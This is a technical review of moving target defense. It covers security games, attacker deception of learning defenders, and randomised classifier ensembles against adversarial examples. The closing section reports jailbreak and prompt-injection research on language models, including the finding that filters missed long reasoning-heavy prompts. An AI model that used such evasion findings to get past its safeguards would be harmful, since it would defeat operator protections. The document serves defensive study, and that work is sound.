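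To find out which lines a defender can enforce, Cheng and colleagues give each target $k$ a weight $\phi_k \ge 0$, with $\phi_K = 0$. The strategy makes the expected change in the weight of the guard's position equal to $\alpha u_d + \beta u_a + \gamma$. If the guard is at a target with weight $\phi_k$, the change can't be less than $-\phi_k$ or more than $\phi^{\max} - \phi_k$, where $\phi^{\max}$ is the largest weight. A strategy exists if and only if some choice of weights satisfies, for every $k$,

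$$-\phi_k \le \alpha U_d^c(k) + \beta U_a^c(k) + \gamma \le \phi^{\max} - \phi_k,$$
$$-\phi^{\min}_{-k} \le \alpha U_d^u(k) + \beta U_a^u(k) + \gamma \le \phi^{\max} - \phi^{\max}_{-k}.$$

The subscript $-k$ means that target $k$ is left out when finding the smallest or largest weight. The second line covers attacks on an unguarded target, when the guard could be at any other target.

Ueda's theorem, which applies to repeated games in general, gives a simpler form of the condition. The defender needs two guard positions, H and L, such that wherever the attack comes, $\alpha u_d + \beta u_a + \gamma$ is at most zero with the guard at H and at least zero with the guard at L. Ueda also excludes the trivial case in which the expression is always zero.

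In a security game, this means that moving the guard to cover H must not raise the expression for an attack on H, and moving it to cover L must not lower the expression for an attack on L. Covering a target normally raises the defender's payoff and lowers the attacker's. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ had opposite signs, or one of them were zero, covering would therefore push the expression in the same direction at every target. So $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must have the same sign, and the line must slope downwards. This rules out equalizers, as well as extortion and generous strategies with a positive $\chi$.

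Cheng and colleagues avoid this conclusion because they assume only that covering a target helps the defender. Their conditions for the three types can be met only if the attacker likes some target at least as much when it is covered as when it is not.

Ueda's condition also makes zero-determinant strategies rare when there are many targets. An attack on any target other than H or L gives the same payoffs whether the guard is at H or L, because the target is unguarded in both cases. Ueda's condition then requires the expression to be zero, so the target's unguarded payoffs must lie on the enforced line. With four targets, two pairs of payoffs normally determine the line. With five or more, at least three pairs must already lie on one line, which would be a coincidence if the payoffs were unrelated.

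### The algorithm

The method that Cheng and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. Choose $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The program first looks for an "ideal" line, on which the defender does as well as under the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. If there is none, it looks for the best line available.
2. Calculate the weights $\phi_k$ from explicit formulas.
3. Calculate the guard's probabilities one target at a time, from target $K-1$ down to target 1, and give target $K$ whatever probability remains.

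A zero-determinant strategy can't do better than the strong Stackelberg equilibrium against an attacker who best-responds, because the equilibrium is by definition the defender's best commitment. This doesn't show that the strategy comes close to the equilibrium.

The ideal line gives the defender no higher payoff than a guard who never leaves target 1. On the line, the attacker always strikes target 1, where the defender's covered payoff is highest, and the guard is always there. The conditions for an ideal line require that the attacker gain no more from hitting any other target unguarded than from failing at target 1, so the attacker has no reason to strike elsewhere even if the guard never moves. They also require that the attacker's payoff at target $K$ be at least as high when it is guarded as when it is not. In an ordinary security game, the attacker does better at an unguarded target,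 so an ideal line never exists.

The search for the best available line has a more serious problem. It looks for the highest defender payoff at any point on an allowed line, but the published program doesn't require the attacker to choose that point. In the game with targets A and B, the program can select the line $2\bar u_d + 3\bar u_a = 7$ and report a payoff of 5, which the defender would get if the attacker always struck A. That line's strategy moves the guard to A and keeps it there. A best-responding attacker then always strikes B, so the defender gets −1.

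No zero-determinant strategy gives the defender more than −0.5 in this game. Write the line as $\bar u_a = b - s\bar u_d$, where Ueda's condition requires $0 < s \le 3$ and $0 \le b \le 3 - s$. An attacker who strikes A with probability 3/8 at every stage is guaranteed an average of 1.5. A best-responding attacker therefore gets at least 1.5, which limits the defender to $(b - 1.5)/s$. An attacker who always strikes B gains three times what the defender loses, which limits the defender to $-b/(3-s)$ when $s < 3$. The first limit is at most −0.5 when $b \le (3-s)/2$, and the second is at most −0.5 when $b$ is larger. The even draw gives the defender −0.5 without any memory, and the threat gives 1.25.

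### Speed

The new method's main attraction is its speed. Cheng and colleagues put its running time at $O(K^3)$, so doubling the number of targets makes it take about eight times as long. They give a worst case of $O(2^{K^3})$ for computing the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. With four targets, $2^{K^3}$ is $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion.

The second figure, $2^{K^3}$, comes from one way of solving the problem, a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each target the attacker might strike after each possible previous stage. It counts every combination of these variables, but most are impossible because the attacker strikes exactly one target per stage. With four targets and 16 possible previous stages, only $4^{16}$ combinations, about 4.3 billion, describe a possible attacker.

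Cheng and colleagues argue that the problem is inherently hard, citing results on the difficulty of finding Nash equilibria in stochastic games. But their game is a plain repeated game, for which Zuo and Tang's linear program quickly finds the best commitment when the defender can use unlimited memory. Restricting the defender to one stage of memory may make the problem harder, because it rules out the threats that the linear program relies on. The restriction also can't raise the defender's best payoff, so a defender whose computer can store more than one stage has little reason to accept it.

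### Two experiments

Cheng and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated network of connected devices. The defender gains $S$ by stopping an attack. Attacking device $k$ reduces the attacker's payoff by $C_k$ and adds $R$ if the attack succeeds. In the settings they tried, the equilibrium strategy gave the defender a payoff equal to or slightly higher than that of the zero-determinant strategy. In 50 random games of each size, with 2 to 15 targets, the zero-determinant strategy took much less time to compute, and this advantage grew with the number of targets.

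The small gap is hard to interpret. $R$ is positive, so guarding a device always hurts the attacker and no ideal line can exist. With five or more devices, any other line requires attack costs that vary in step with the costs of moving protection. If the payoffs in the random games were unrelated, the larger games would have had no zero-determinant strategy apart from the trivial case.

The experiment also charges the defender a switching cost that doesn't depend on where protection was or whether it moved. When the attacker strikes device $k$, the charge is the average cost of moving protection to $k$ from every place it could have been, including $k$ itself. If there are three devices and every move costs 3, the defender is charged 2 at every stage. A defender who never moves should incur no cost, and one who moves at every stage should incur 3 each time. Because both are charged the same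 amount, the experiment can't show whether a strategy reduces switching costs.

In the second experiment, on crowdsourcing, a requester checks one of several tasks at each stage, and a worker chooses which task to work on. The worker switches between being honest and malicious every 10, 20 or 50 stages. Compared with the equilibrium strategy, the zero-determinant strategy gave the requester a steadier average payoff when the worker started out honest and a higher payoff when the worker started out malicious.

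This doesn't contradict the proof that the equilibrium is at least as good, because the proof assumes an attacker with fixed payoffs who best-responds. But it suggests that a strategy designed for one opponent can do badly when the opponent changes, as also happens when attackers pretend to be of another type. The result may not carry over to guarding targets, though, because an honest worker is paid only for tasks that the requester checks and so prefers "guarded" targets, as the upward-sloping lines require.

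An earlier study of two-target games, *Zero-Determinant Strategy in Stochastic Stackelberg Asymmetric Security Game* (Cheng, Chen and Hong, 2023), also found an advantage against opponents who don't best-respond. The attacker in its model mixes a best response with a fixed "stubborn" strategy. Zero-determinant strategies could earn more than the equilibrium strategy when the attacker was mostly stubborn, and had a bounded loss when the attacker mostly best-responded. However, a fully stubborn attacker in this model keeps striking target 1 after striking it once, so a defender who recognised the pattern could do better still by leaving the guard there.

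## Adapting the strategy as information arrives

A defender may change the probabilities during a contest because the attack has advanced, so that different targets now matter, or because the defender has learned something about the attacker. The strategies in this section respond to such new information. They differ from Markov strategies fixed in advance, which respond only to the defender's own position, and from threats, which respond to the attacker in order to influence what it does next.

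### An intrusion that advances step by step

Many networks have layers of protection, so an attacker who breaks through one layer faces the next. In *Game-Theoretic Approach to Feedback-Driven Multi-stage Moving Target Defense*, Zhu and Başar (2013) modeled a defender who keeps changing the configuration of such a system. The contest at each layer is a zero-sum game, so the defender's best probabilities of choosing each configuration can differ from layer to layer.

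The two-target game can serve as the first step of such an intrusion. Suppose an attacker can enter a network through the web server or the mail server, and the defender has one detector, which ends the intrusion if it is in the right place. From the web server, the attacker can go on to a database worth 12 or an archive worth 4. From the mail server, there are two mailboxes worth 2 each. If $V(s)$ is the defender's expected loss when the intrusion has reached point $s$, then

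$$V(s) = \mathrm{val}\Big[\ell(s,d,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,d,a)\,V(s')\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the immediate loss and $P$ gives the chance that the intrusion moves on to $s'$. The defender solves the last step first:

| Where the attacker is | Where to put the detector | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Database 3/4, archive 1/4 | 3 |
| Mail server | Each mailbox 1/2 | 1 |
| Outside | Web server 3/4, mail server 1/4 | 0.75 |

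Breaking into a server causes no damage in itself, but it is worth 3 or 1 to the attacker because of what the attacker can do next. A defender who counted only the immediate damage at each layer would see no reason to guard the entrances. The defender also has to know where the attacker is, which is easy to work out here. If the detector was at the web server and raised no alarm, an attacker who is still active must have come through the mail server.

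Real detectors miss attacks and raise false alarms, and real networks are larger. A network of 20 machines, each either compromised or not, has about a million possible states. In *Multi-Stage Attack Graph Security Games*, Nguyen, Wright and colleagues (2017) model this problem with a Bayesian attack graph, which maps the steps an attacker can take through a network and the probability that each will work. Because the game is too large to solve exactly, they wrote rules of thumb for both players based on the shape of the graph, simulated the rules against each other, and looked for equilibria among them. Their defense rules held up well when the defender was uncertain about the network's state. However, the equilibria account only for the rules they included, so an attacker using a different rule might do better.

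### A feedback rule with a cost of change

At each layer, the defender in Zhu and Başar's model may not know how much damage each attack can do. Huang and Zhu (2019) set out the learning rule in *Strategic Learning for Active, Adaptive, and Autonomous Cyber Defense*. The defender keeps an estimate $\hat r_h$ of the risk of each configuration $h$. After a stage with damage $r$, the defender updates the estimate for the configuration in use:

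$$\hat r_h \leftarrow \hat r_h + \mu\,(r - \hat r_h).$$

The defender then changes the probability $f_h$ of each configuration to

$$f_h' = \frac{f_h\,e^{-\hat r_h/\epsilon}}{\sum_j f_j\,e^{-\hat r_j/\epsilon}}.$$

This formula gives the probabilities $f_h'$ that minimise the estimated risk plus $\epsilon$ times a penalty for change, $\sum_h f_h' \ln(f_h'/f_h)$, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. A large $\epsilon$ therefore makes the defender change the probabilities slowly.

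Huang and Zhu illustrate the model with two configurations and three flaws. Configuration 1 has flaws 1 and 2, and configuration 2 has flaws 2 and 3. Suppose the three flaws allow damage of 4, 1 and 2. The defender's best strategy is then to use configuration 1 a third of the time, which limits the average loss to 4/3.

A defender who doesn't know these numbers might start with equal probabilities and estimates of zero. With $\mu = 0.5$, two successful attacks have the following effect:

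| | Estimated risks of configurations 1 and 2 | Probability of configuration 1, $\epsilon = 2$ | Probability of configuration 1, $\epsilon = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Configuration 1 in use, damage 4 | 2, 0 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Configuration 2 in use, damage 2 | 2, 1 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

Although the second attack hit configuration 2, the defender still shifts further towards it because its estimated risk remains lower. With $\epsilon = 2$, the defender has now shifted too far towards configuration 2, and an attacker who knew this could use flaw 3 to gain 1.64 on average.

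The cost of change in this rule depends on how much the defender changes the probabilities, not on how often the system switches configurations. If the defender always draws between the two configurations with equal probability, the cost is zero, although the system switches in half of all stages. A company that has to restructure a database at every switch would need to add that cost separately.

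It is also unclear whether the strategies converge under this rule. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021) reports that they converge to the equilibrium under mild conditions when both players learn this way. Huang and Zhu describe a weaker result, that players at the equilibrium stay there. In the example, if the attacker uses the same rule to favor damaging attacks and both players take small steps, they circle the equilibrium because each reacts to the other's recent moves.

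The convergence conditions also require the learning rates to shrink over time, for example as $1/t$. At that rate, an observation at the thousandth stage moves an estimate by only a thousandth of the difference between them. This works well if the attacker never changes, but it makes the defender slow to respond to a new attacker.

### Estimating whether the attacker is already inside

*Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (Datar and Dujardin, 2025) models a defender who can reimage a system, which restores it to its original state and removes any intruder. The defender sees some of the attacker's probes but not whether they worked, and so keeps a belief $b$, the probability that the attacker is in control.

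Suppose each probe succeeds 20% of the time. A detected probe raises the defender's belief from $b$ to $b + 0.2(1-b)$, so three in a row raise it from 0 to 0.20, then 0.36, then 0.49. Datar and Dujardin prove that the defender's best response is to reimage once the belief passes a threshold. If that threshold were 0.45, the defender would reimage after the third probe.

This result makes learning much easier, since each player has to find only a threshold. Datar and Dujardin use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its strategy by trial and error. The defender and attacker take turns improving their thresholds while the other's stays fixed. In simulations of a single system, the defender waited longer when reimaging carried a larger penalty. The attacker received a reward of 1 for each period in control. It never probed when the penalty for reimaging was small and each probe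 reduced its reward by 0.05 or 0.1.

The simulations didn't compare the method with any other defense, so they don't show how much it improves on reimaging at regular intervals. The model also lets the attacker's strategy depend on the defender's belief, which a real attacker could know only by seeing which probes the defender had detected. Reimaging restores the same configuration, so an attacker can exploit the same flaw again.

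In *From Reconnaissance to Response*, Hossain and Calboreanu (2026) use a similar threshold to decide when to isolate a company's network. Their program updates the probability of an attack as security alerts arrive. Using figures based on the 2023 attacks on two casino companies, they estimate the cost of isolation at \$15 million and the expected loss at \$92.58 million. On those figures alone, isolation is worthwhile once the chance of the loss exceeds about 16%. In their simulations, the program ignored brief background noise and isolated the network within seconds of sustained probing. The example shows another risk of responding to evidence, though isolation is not strictly moving target defense. An attacker who could fake enough alerts might cause a \$15 million shutdown without breaking in.

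### Learning against several types of attacker

The web application with four configurations faced three types of attacker, and the defender knew only how common each type was. Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) extend that model in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games*. The current configuration is now the state of the game, so the defender can choose different probabilities in each one. The defender also doesn't have to know the payoffs or switching costs in advance, because a program learns them in a simulator:

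1. The program draws an attacker type from the known probabilities. Both players choose actions, usually from their current strategies but occasionally at random.
2. The simulator returns each player's payoff $r$ and the next configuration $s'$.
3. The program updates its estimate of what that pair of actions is worth in configuration $s$, to $(1-\alpha)Q + \alpha[r + \gamma V(s')]$. Here $Q$ is the old estimate, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $V(s')$ is the estimated value of continuing from $s'$.
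4. The program solves the Bayesian Stackelberg game for configuration $s$ using the new estimates. It includes every attacker type, because a change in the defender's strategy may alter how all of them respond.

Sengupta and Kambhampati prove that this process converges to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In their experiments, it did better than a uniform draw in all four configurations, and better than the earlier memoryless strategy in the two configurations that strategy uses. Another learning method, which did not account for an attacker who responds strategically, did as well in two configurations but worse in the other two. In one of those two, it kept moving towards whatever had recently worked, the attacker followed, and it did worse than a uniform draw.

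The size of the improvement is doubtful. In two configurations, the new strategy's payoff was close to 0, the highest possible. But the best single-stage commitment in the original web application had a security payoff of −3.25. The attacker's actions don't affect which configuration comes next, so an attacker who knows the probabilities can best-respond at every stage. If the payoffs are the same, no strategy should average more than −3.25 against such an attacker. The new strategy probably scored higher because the simulated attackers hadn't yet found their best attacks. One type had 269 attacks to choose from, and Sengupta and Kambhampati attribute a sudden drop in the defender's payoff in one trial to attackers discovering powerful ones.

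They also tested the method on a cloud network where the defender moves intrusion detectors as an attack advances. With only one attacker type, the method did better than the uniform draw and the other learning method in at least one of the three states where the game continues.

The program keeps the probabilities of the attacker types fixed, so it never learns which type it is facing. It does all its learning against simulated attackers, and the defender then uses the resulting Markov strategy without changing it. Sengupta and Kambhampati say that a defender who could practise against a real attacker should update the type probabilities too, but they consider this nearly impossible because reinforcement learning needs so many attempts.

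*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Moving Target Defense Temporal Decision-Making Approach* (Sun, Fei and colleagues, 2025) combines FlipIt with a Stackelberg game and uses reinforcement learning to decide when to move. In *Simulation-Informed Bayesian Stackelberg Defense for Multi-Stage Cyber Attacks*, Shen, He and Zhang (2026) update the probabilities of attacker types during an attack. Their game has five stages, with five actions for each player at each stage. The attacker best-responds to the defender's commitment, and only the defender learns. A simulator predicts how each type would behave, and the defender gives less weight to evidence when the prediction is less certain. They ran 30 paired trials on a simulated network of ten machines.

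### How an attacker can mislead a learning defender

If the defender updates its beliefs about the attacker's type, the attacker has a reason to behave like a different type. Suppose that in the two-target game, half of all attackers can reach only the second target, where the defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds. The rest can also reach the first, where the defender loses 3. In a single stage, the defender should still cover the first target with probability 3/4, and either type then gains 0.75 on average.

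Now suppose the defender assumes that unrestricted attackers strike the second target three quarters of the time, as in the zero-sum equilibrium. After $n$ attacks in a row on the second target, Bayes's rule gives the probability that the attacker is unrestricted as

$$\frac{0.75^n}{1 + 0.75^n}.$$

This value falls from 0.5 to 0.43, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.24. Once it is below 1/4, the defender does best to switch from the first target to the second in the next stage. Against a restricted attacker, this switch reduces the loss from 0.75 per stage to zero.

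An unrestricted attacker can strike the second target four times, still gaining 0.75 each time, and then hit the unguarded first target for 3, which brings its total over five stages to 6 instead of 3.75. The attack on the first target reveals the deception, so the defender returns to the original draw and the attacker can't repeat the trick. If every unrestricted attacker does this, the defender loses an extra 2.25 once to each of them but saves 0.75 per stage against each restricted attacker from the fifth stage onwards. Learning is worthwhile if attackers stay for more than seven stages. If attackers can return under new identities every five stages, the deception works every time and they gain 1.2 per stage.

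*Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) analyses a game in which both players see all past actions and the defender uses Bayes's rule to update the probabilities of the attacker types. The attacker knows this and weighs the gain from each attack against its effect on the defender's later choices. Deception can benefit the attacker only before the last stage, because the defender makes no choices after it.

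They look for a perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which both players best-respond at every point and the defender's beliefs are consistent with how each type behaves. They prove that there is always one in which both strategies depend only on the past attacks and not on where the guards were. With five targets, one guard and five stages, this leaves 625 possible histories before the last stage instead of 390,625. In their experiments, a defender who took the evidence at face value lost significantly to deceptive attackers, while allowing for deception avoided most of that loss.

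Deception can also work against a defender who learns first and then commits. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) show in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that an attacker who responds untruthfully normally leads the defender to learn a maximin strategy, which makes the defender's worst case as good as possible. The defender gains nothing from learning this strategy, because it can be calculated without knowing anything about the attacker. *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* also found significant losses for the defender in simulations of a one-shot game where the attacker imitates another type of attacker.

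### Ways to limit the damage

Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit to a policy, a rule set in advance for which strategy to use in response to each thing the defender might learn. The defender designs the policy knowing that the attacker will then choose which type to imitate. They give a method that finds the best policy in polynomial time, and a less exact one for when the attacker's possible payoffs are infinite in number or unknown. In their tests, these policies did significantly better than strategies that ignored the imitation.

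Adapting to an attacker's behavior doesn't always help the defender. Suppose the defender in the two-target game classifies each attacker once, by its behavior, and then keeps to one strategy against it. Reducing coverage of the first target by 0.1 for attackers who appear restricted improves the defender's payoff by 0.1 per stage against those who are restricted. But unrestricted attackers will imitate restricted ones and gain 0.3. If there are equal numbers of each type, the defender does best to treat all attackers the same.

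The defender can also limit how far the strategy may shift. In the repeated example, the defender might never let coverage of the first target fall below 0.5. A deceptive attacker then gains 1.5 at the fifth stage instead of 3, but the defender saves only 0.25 per stage against a restricted attacker instead of 0.75. The limit reduces the risk and the benefit by the same proportion, so learning still benefits the defender only if attackers stay for more than seven stages. The cost of change in Zhu and Başar's rule slows each step but doesn't limit the total shift, so enough steps in the same direction can still leave a configuration almost unused.

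The defender can also hide information. Huang and Zhu simulated attacks on a chemical plant where the attacker could pose as a legitimate user and the defender could hide whether the system was basic or sophisticated. In one case, the attacker's deception cost the defender \$55,570 compared with full information, and the defender's own deception reduced this loss to \$35,570. Huang and Zhu call this a reduction of up to 64%, but by these figures it is 36%. Identifying the attacker correctly was still better for the defender than deceiving it.

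Defenders can also train against a wide range of attackers. Li and Zheng's *Robust Moving Target Defense against Unknown Attacks* (2022) does this with meta-learning, which trains a program on many related problems so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The defender needs only a rough idea of the possible attacks, and the defense still worked against attacks that weren't in the training set. Quick adaptation helps against an unfamiliar attacker, but it also lets a few misleading attacks change the defender's strategy. Training would therefore need to include attackers who imitate other types and then change their behavior.

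## Switching between machine-learning models

The configurations a defender switches between can be machine-learning models. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into categories. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing an image so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. For example, someone might alter a cheque so that a bank's classifier reads a 1 as a 9. If the bank picks one of several classifiers at random for each cheque, the attacker doesn't know which one will read it.

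Each query is a stage of the game. The defender's payoff is accuracy, the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly. Since many users are honest, the defender must classify both ordinary and hostile inputs well.

### A game with two models

In *MTDeep*, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) measured the payoffs for such a game on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their classifiers included a convolutional network (CNN) and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN), and they built an attack for each. The table gives each network's accuracy.

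| | Honest images | Attack built for the CNN | Attack built for the HRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1% | 11.6% | 74.7% |
| HRNN | 98.7% | 35.7% | 9.7% |

An attacker who knows that the defender always uses the CNN will choose the first attack and hold accuracy to 11.6%. If the defender instead draws the CNN with probability $p$, the two attacks are equally good when

$$0.116p + 0.357(1-p) = 0.747p + 0.097(1-p), \qquad p \approx 0.29.$$

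Accuracy is then 28.7% under either attack, compared with 23.7% if the two models were chosen with equal probability. The CNN correctly classifies three quarters of the images in the second attack, so using it a small share of the time is enough to make that attack unattractive.

On clean images, choosing a model at random lowers accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. The defender should therefore randomise if more than about 1.6% of the images are adversarial, and otherwise always use the CNN.

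### Attacks that transfer between models

The draw still leaves the system wrong on 71% of hostile images, because the attack built for the CNN also fools the HRNN 64% of the time. Researchers say that such an attack transfers. Suppose the defender draws evenly from $K$ models, and each attack always fools the model it targets and fools any other with probability $t$. The attack then succeeds with probability

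$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,t}{K}.$$

| Transfer probability $t$ | Success against two models | Success against ten models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 55% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The success rate never falls below $t$, however many models the defender adds. In the MNIST experiment, adding a network of a third type raised the best accuracy only from 28.7% to 29.2%.

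Sengupta and colleagues propose a measure of how little attacks transfer, which they call differential immunity. For each attack $u$, let $h_u$ be the percentage of images on which it fools the most vulnerable network, and $l_u$ the percentage for the least vulnerable one. The measure is then equal to

$$\delta = 1 - \max_u \frac{l_u}{1 + h_u}.$$

A value near 1 means every attack leaves at least one network almost unaffected. The three MNIST networks scored 0.29, although their designs were very different.

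### The first systems

MTDeep was an early proposal to apply moving target defense to neural networks. Sengupta and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with six well-known networks. The attacks were "universal perturbations", each a single pattern that makes one network misclassify most images it is added to. When every image had been attacked, choosing a network at random with the best probabilities gave an accuracy of 42%, compared with 22% for the best single network.

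The attacker in these calculations knows the probabilities, as in a security game, but can choose only among attacks that each target one network. For MNIST networks that had already learned from attack images (adversarial training), *MTDeep* reports that the random draw was wrong about 24% of the time and the best single network 20%. The 24% figure can't be right for the best strategy, since the defender could always use that single network. The published payoffs imply that the best strategy has an error rate of about 16%. Choosing each network equally often would give 23%, so the reported figure may belong to that strategy.

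*Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that with only three to six known models, an attacker might find one image that fools them all. Its system, fMTD, generates new models on each device and combines their answers instead of relying on one.

In *EI-MTD*, Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020) wanted to protect devices such as cameras, which can't run large models. They trained six small models to imitate a large, robust one and penalized them for sharing weaknesses. For each image, a controller picked one of the six at random, using probabilities from a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The attackers couldn't see these models, so they built attacks on stand-in models of their own and relied on the attacks carrying over. According to the published payoffs for one of the four attacks on ImageNet, an attacker who picks the best of five stand-ins can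 reduce accuracy to 31% against the best single model and to 41% against random switching.

Training the models to be less alike raised accuracy from 27% to 48%, though this may also have made each model more robust on its own. Qian and colleagues argue that switching prevents an attacker from finding the best stand-in. But an attacker can still send test images and see which stand-in's attacks have the highest average success rate, which is enough for a best response. The game assumes that the attacker knows the switching probabilities, but none of the test attacks targeted the six models together.

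*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) makes ten models by randomly altering a base model and retraining the copies, some of them on attack images (adversarial training). It replaces all ten after 1,000 queries. Between replacements, it returns the answer of the most confident model rather than choosing a model at random. The second version adds a detector that sends unusual-looking images only to the models with adversarial training.

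The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Nine of the ten models were trained on attack images, and the detector was on the more sensitive of two settings.

| Images | One ordinary model | One adversarially trained model | First Morphence | Morphence-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 83.6% | 75.4% | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| FGSM attack | 20.0% | 36.6% | 38.8% | 46.8% |
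| PGD attack | 10.1% | 14.5% | 10.3% | 52.0% |
| C&W attack | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.9% | 44.7% |
| SPSA attack | 39.0% | 59.1% | 62.8% | 75.1% |

Both versions replace their models equally often, so the rise from 10% to 52% under the PGD attack comes from the detector, not from movement. The FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks targeted the base model, and only the SPSA attack queried the system itself. The system did not choose models at random, so an attacker with copies of the ten models and the detector could work out which model would answer.

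Amich and colleagues also tested whether replacing the models stops old attacks. On MNIST, 87% of the attacks that had fooled the first set of models failed against later sets. On CIFAR-10 only 21% failed, so an attacker could reuse most of them.

### Can a random draw beat every single model?

Switching randomly between models can, in principle, reduce an attacker's success. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives the example of an image that an attacker can change to fool either of two classifiers, but not both at once. The attacker can always fool a classifier used alone, but choosing between the two with a fair coin toss makes any attack fail at least half the time.

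Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved, in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, that randomising improves the worst case for any two-category classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. The defender uses that classifier most of the time and occasionally switches to a second one, chosen to do best against the best attack on the first. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't randomise and is penalised for changing images. It doesn't establish how large the improvement will be.

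They then trained a pair of models this way. On CIFAR-10, the mixture correctly classified 55% of attacked images, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained model. The attacker in this test knew both models and the exact probability of using each.

Two years later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the test had been too easy. The standard attack could miss changes that would have fooled one of the models, even though it had all the information it needed to find them. They trained their own pair by the same method and tried a stronger attack designed for mixtures. The mixture's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 40.7%, below the single model's 45.7%. The mixture also did worse than the single model in all their other comparisons, which covered five network designs and four image datasets, so the defender would have done best by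 never using the second model.

This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes that a better mixture exists but not that a particular training method will find it. It also shows that for a test to be convincing, the attacker must use the probabilities well, not just know them.

The same paper shows why low transfer of attacks between models can be misleading. It tested three models designed to have different weaknesses. Each was right about 87% of the time on attacks built for the others, but always wrong on attacks built for itself. If an attacker had to target one model at a time, a defender choosing among the three with equal probability would therefore be right about 58% of the time. The stronger attack, aimed at all three together, reduced accuracy to 15%. Some images fooled several of the models, but attacks on one model at a time seldom found them.

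### An exact condition for two models

The following year, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two models helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool each model. Let $D$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either model but no single change fools both. An even draw then fails on a share

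$$\frac{\eta_1 + \eta_2 - D}{2}$$

of images, and it beats the better model if and only if $D > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$.

Suppose an attacker can fool one model on 50% of images and the other on 60%. If $D$ is 30%, the even draw fails on 40% of images, which is less than either model alone. If $D$ is 5%, it fails on 52.5%, which is more than the first model's 50%, so the defender should always use the first model.

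If drawing a model at random helps at all, the defender does best by drawing each of the two models with equal probability. On the images counted in $D$, the attacker targets whichever model is more likely, so equal probabilities are best there. On the other images, the loss changes at a constant rate as the probabilities change. The total loss is therefore lowest either at equal probabilities or when the defender always uses the same model. The best probabilities in the MNIST game were unequal because the attacker had to choose one type of attack for all images, whereas this attacker chooses the best change for each image.

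The condition also explains why the 2020 pair failed. An attacker could fool the second model on every image and the first on about 54%. Mixing would have helped only if $D$ had been above 46%, so the two models would have needed separate weaknesses on most of the images where both could be fooled.

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people who change their behavior to get a better classification, as a loan applicant might. It proves that, under certain conditions, choosing between two classifiers with equal probability outperforms every fixed classifier. Both classifiers should be accurate, but people should have to game them in different ways.

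### How much is left against a strong attacker

Dbouk and Shanbhag used their condition to design BARRE, a training method in which each new model learns from attacks on the whole mixture so far. They tested it against a version of their stronger attack, giving the attacker all the models and their probabilities. On CIFAR-10, five small networks classified 47.4% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42.0% for one network, a modest improvement. If an attacker could fool each of five models on 58% of images but never fool two with the same change, choosing a model at random with equal probability would fail on only 11.6%.

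Much of the improvement came simply from having several models. Five networks that the researchers trained separately, from different random starting points, reached 45.8%.

The random draw also did no better than a fixed combination of models. Accuracy under attack was 46.3% when the defender ran four networks on every image and combined their outputs, and 46.4% when it drew at random from four BARRE networks. The draw's advantage in this experiment was that it needed only a quarter of the computing for each image.

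*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect fixed combinations to do well. It studies classifiers that add random noise to each input. A defender can draw the noise several times in advance, reuse those draws for every input, and return the majority answer. With enough draws, this fixed classifier is likely to perform about as well under attack as the random one. Pinot and colleagues' theorem still implies that some mixture would do better than the fixed classifier if attacks carry a penalty, but the difference could be tiny.

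### Language models

The experiments so far all used images. In a system built on a language model, the defender could vary the model, the filters that screen users' messages, or the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. *SoK* (2026) surveys defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and classifies the defenses by where they act in such a system. Switching costs would differ greatly depending on what the defender varies, because an operator can replace a system prompt almost for free, while some defenses require retraining the model.

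The benefit would again depend on whether one prompt gets past all the alternatives, and the evidence is indirect. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tried a large set of hostile prompts on several openly available models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The models responded very differently, and some gave no answer at all. This is encouraging for a defender who wants to switch models, although different responses don't prove that the models have separate weaknesses. The study also tested several simple filters, which stopped straightforward attacks but consistently missed long prompts with a lot of reasoning. Choosing one of these filters at random would therefore do little to stop such a prompt.

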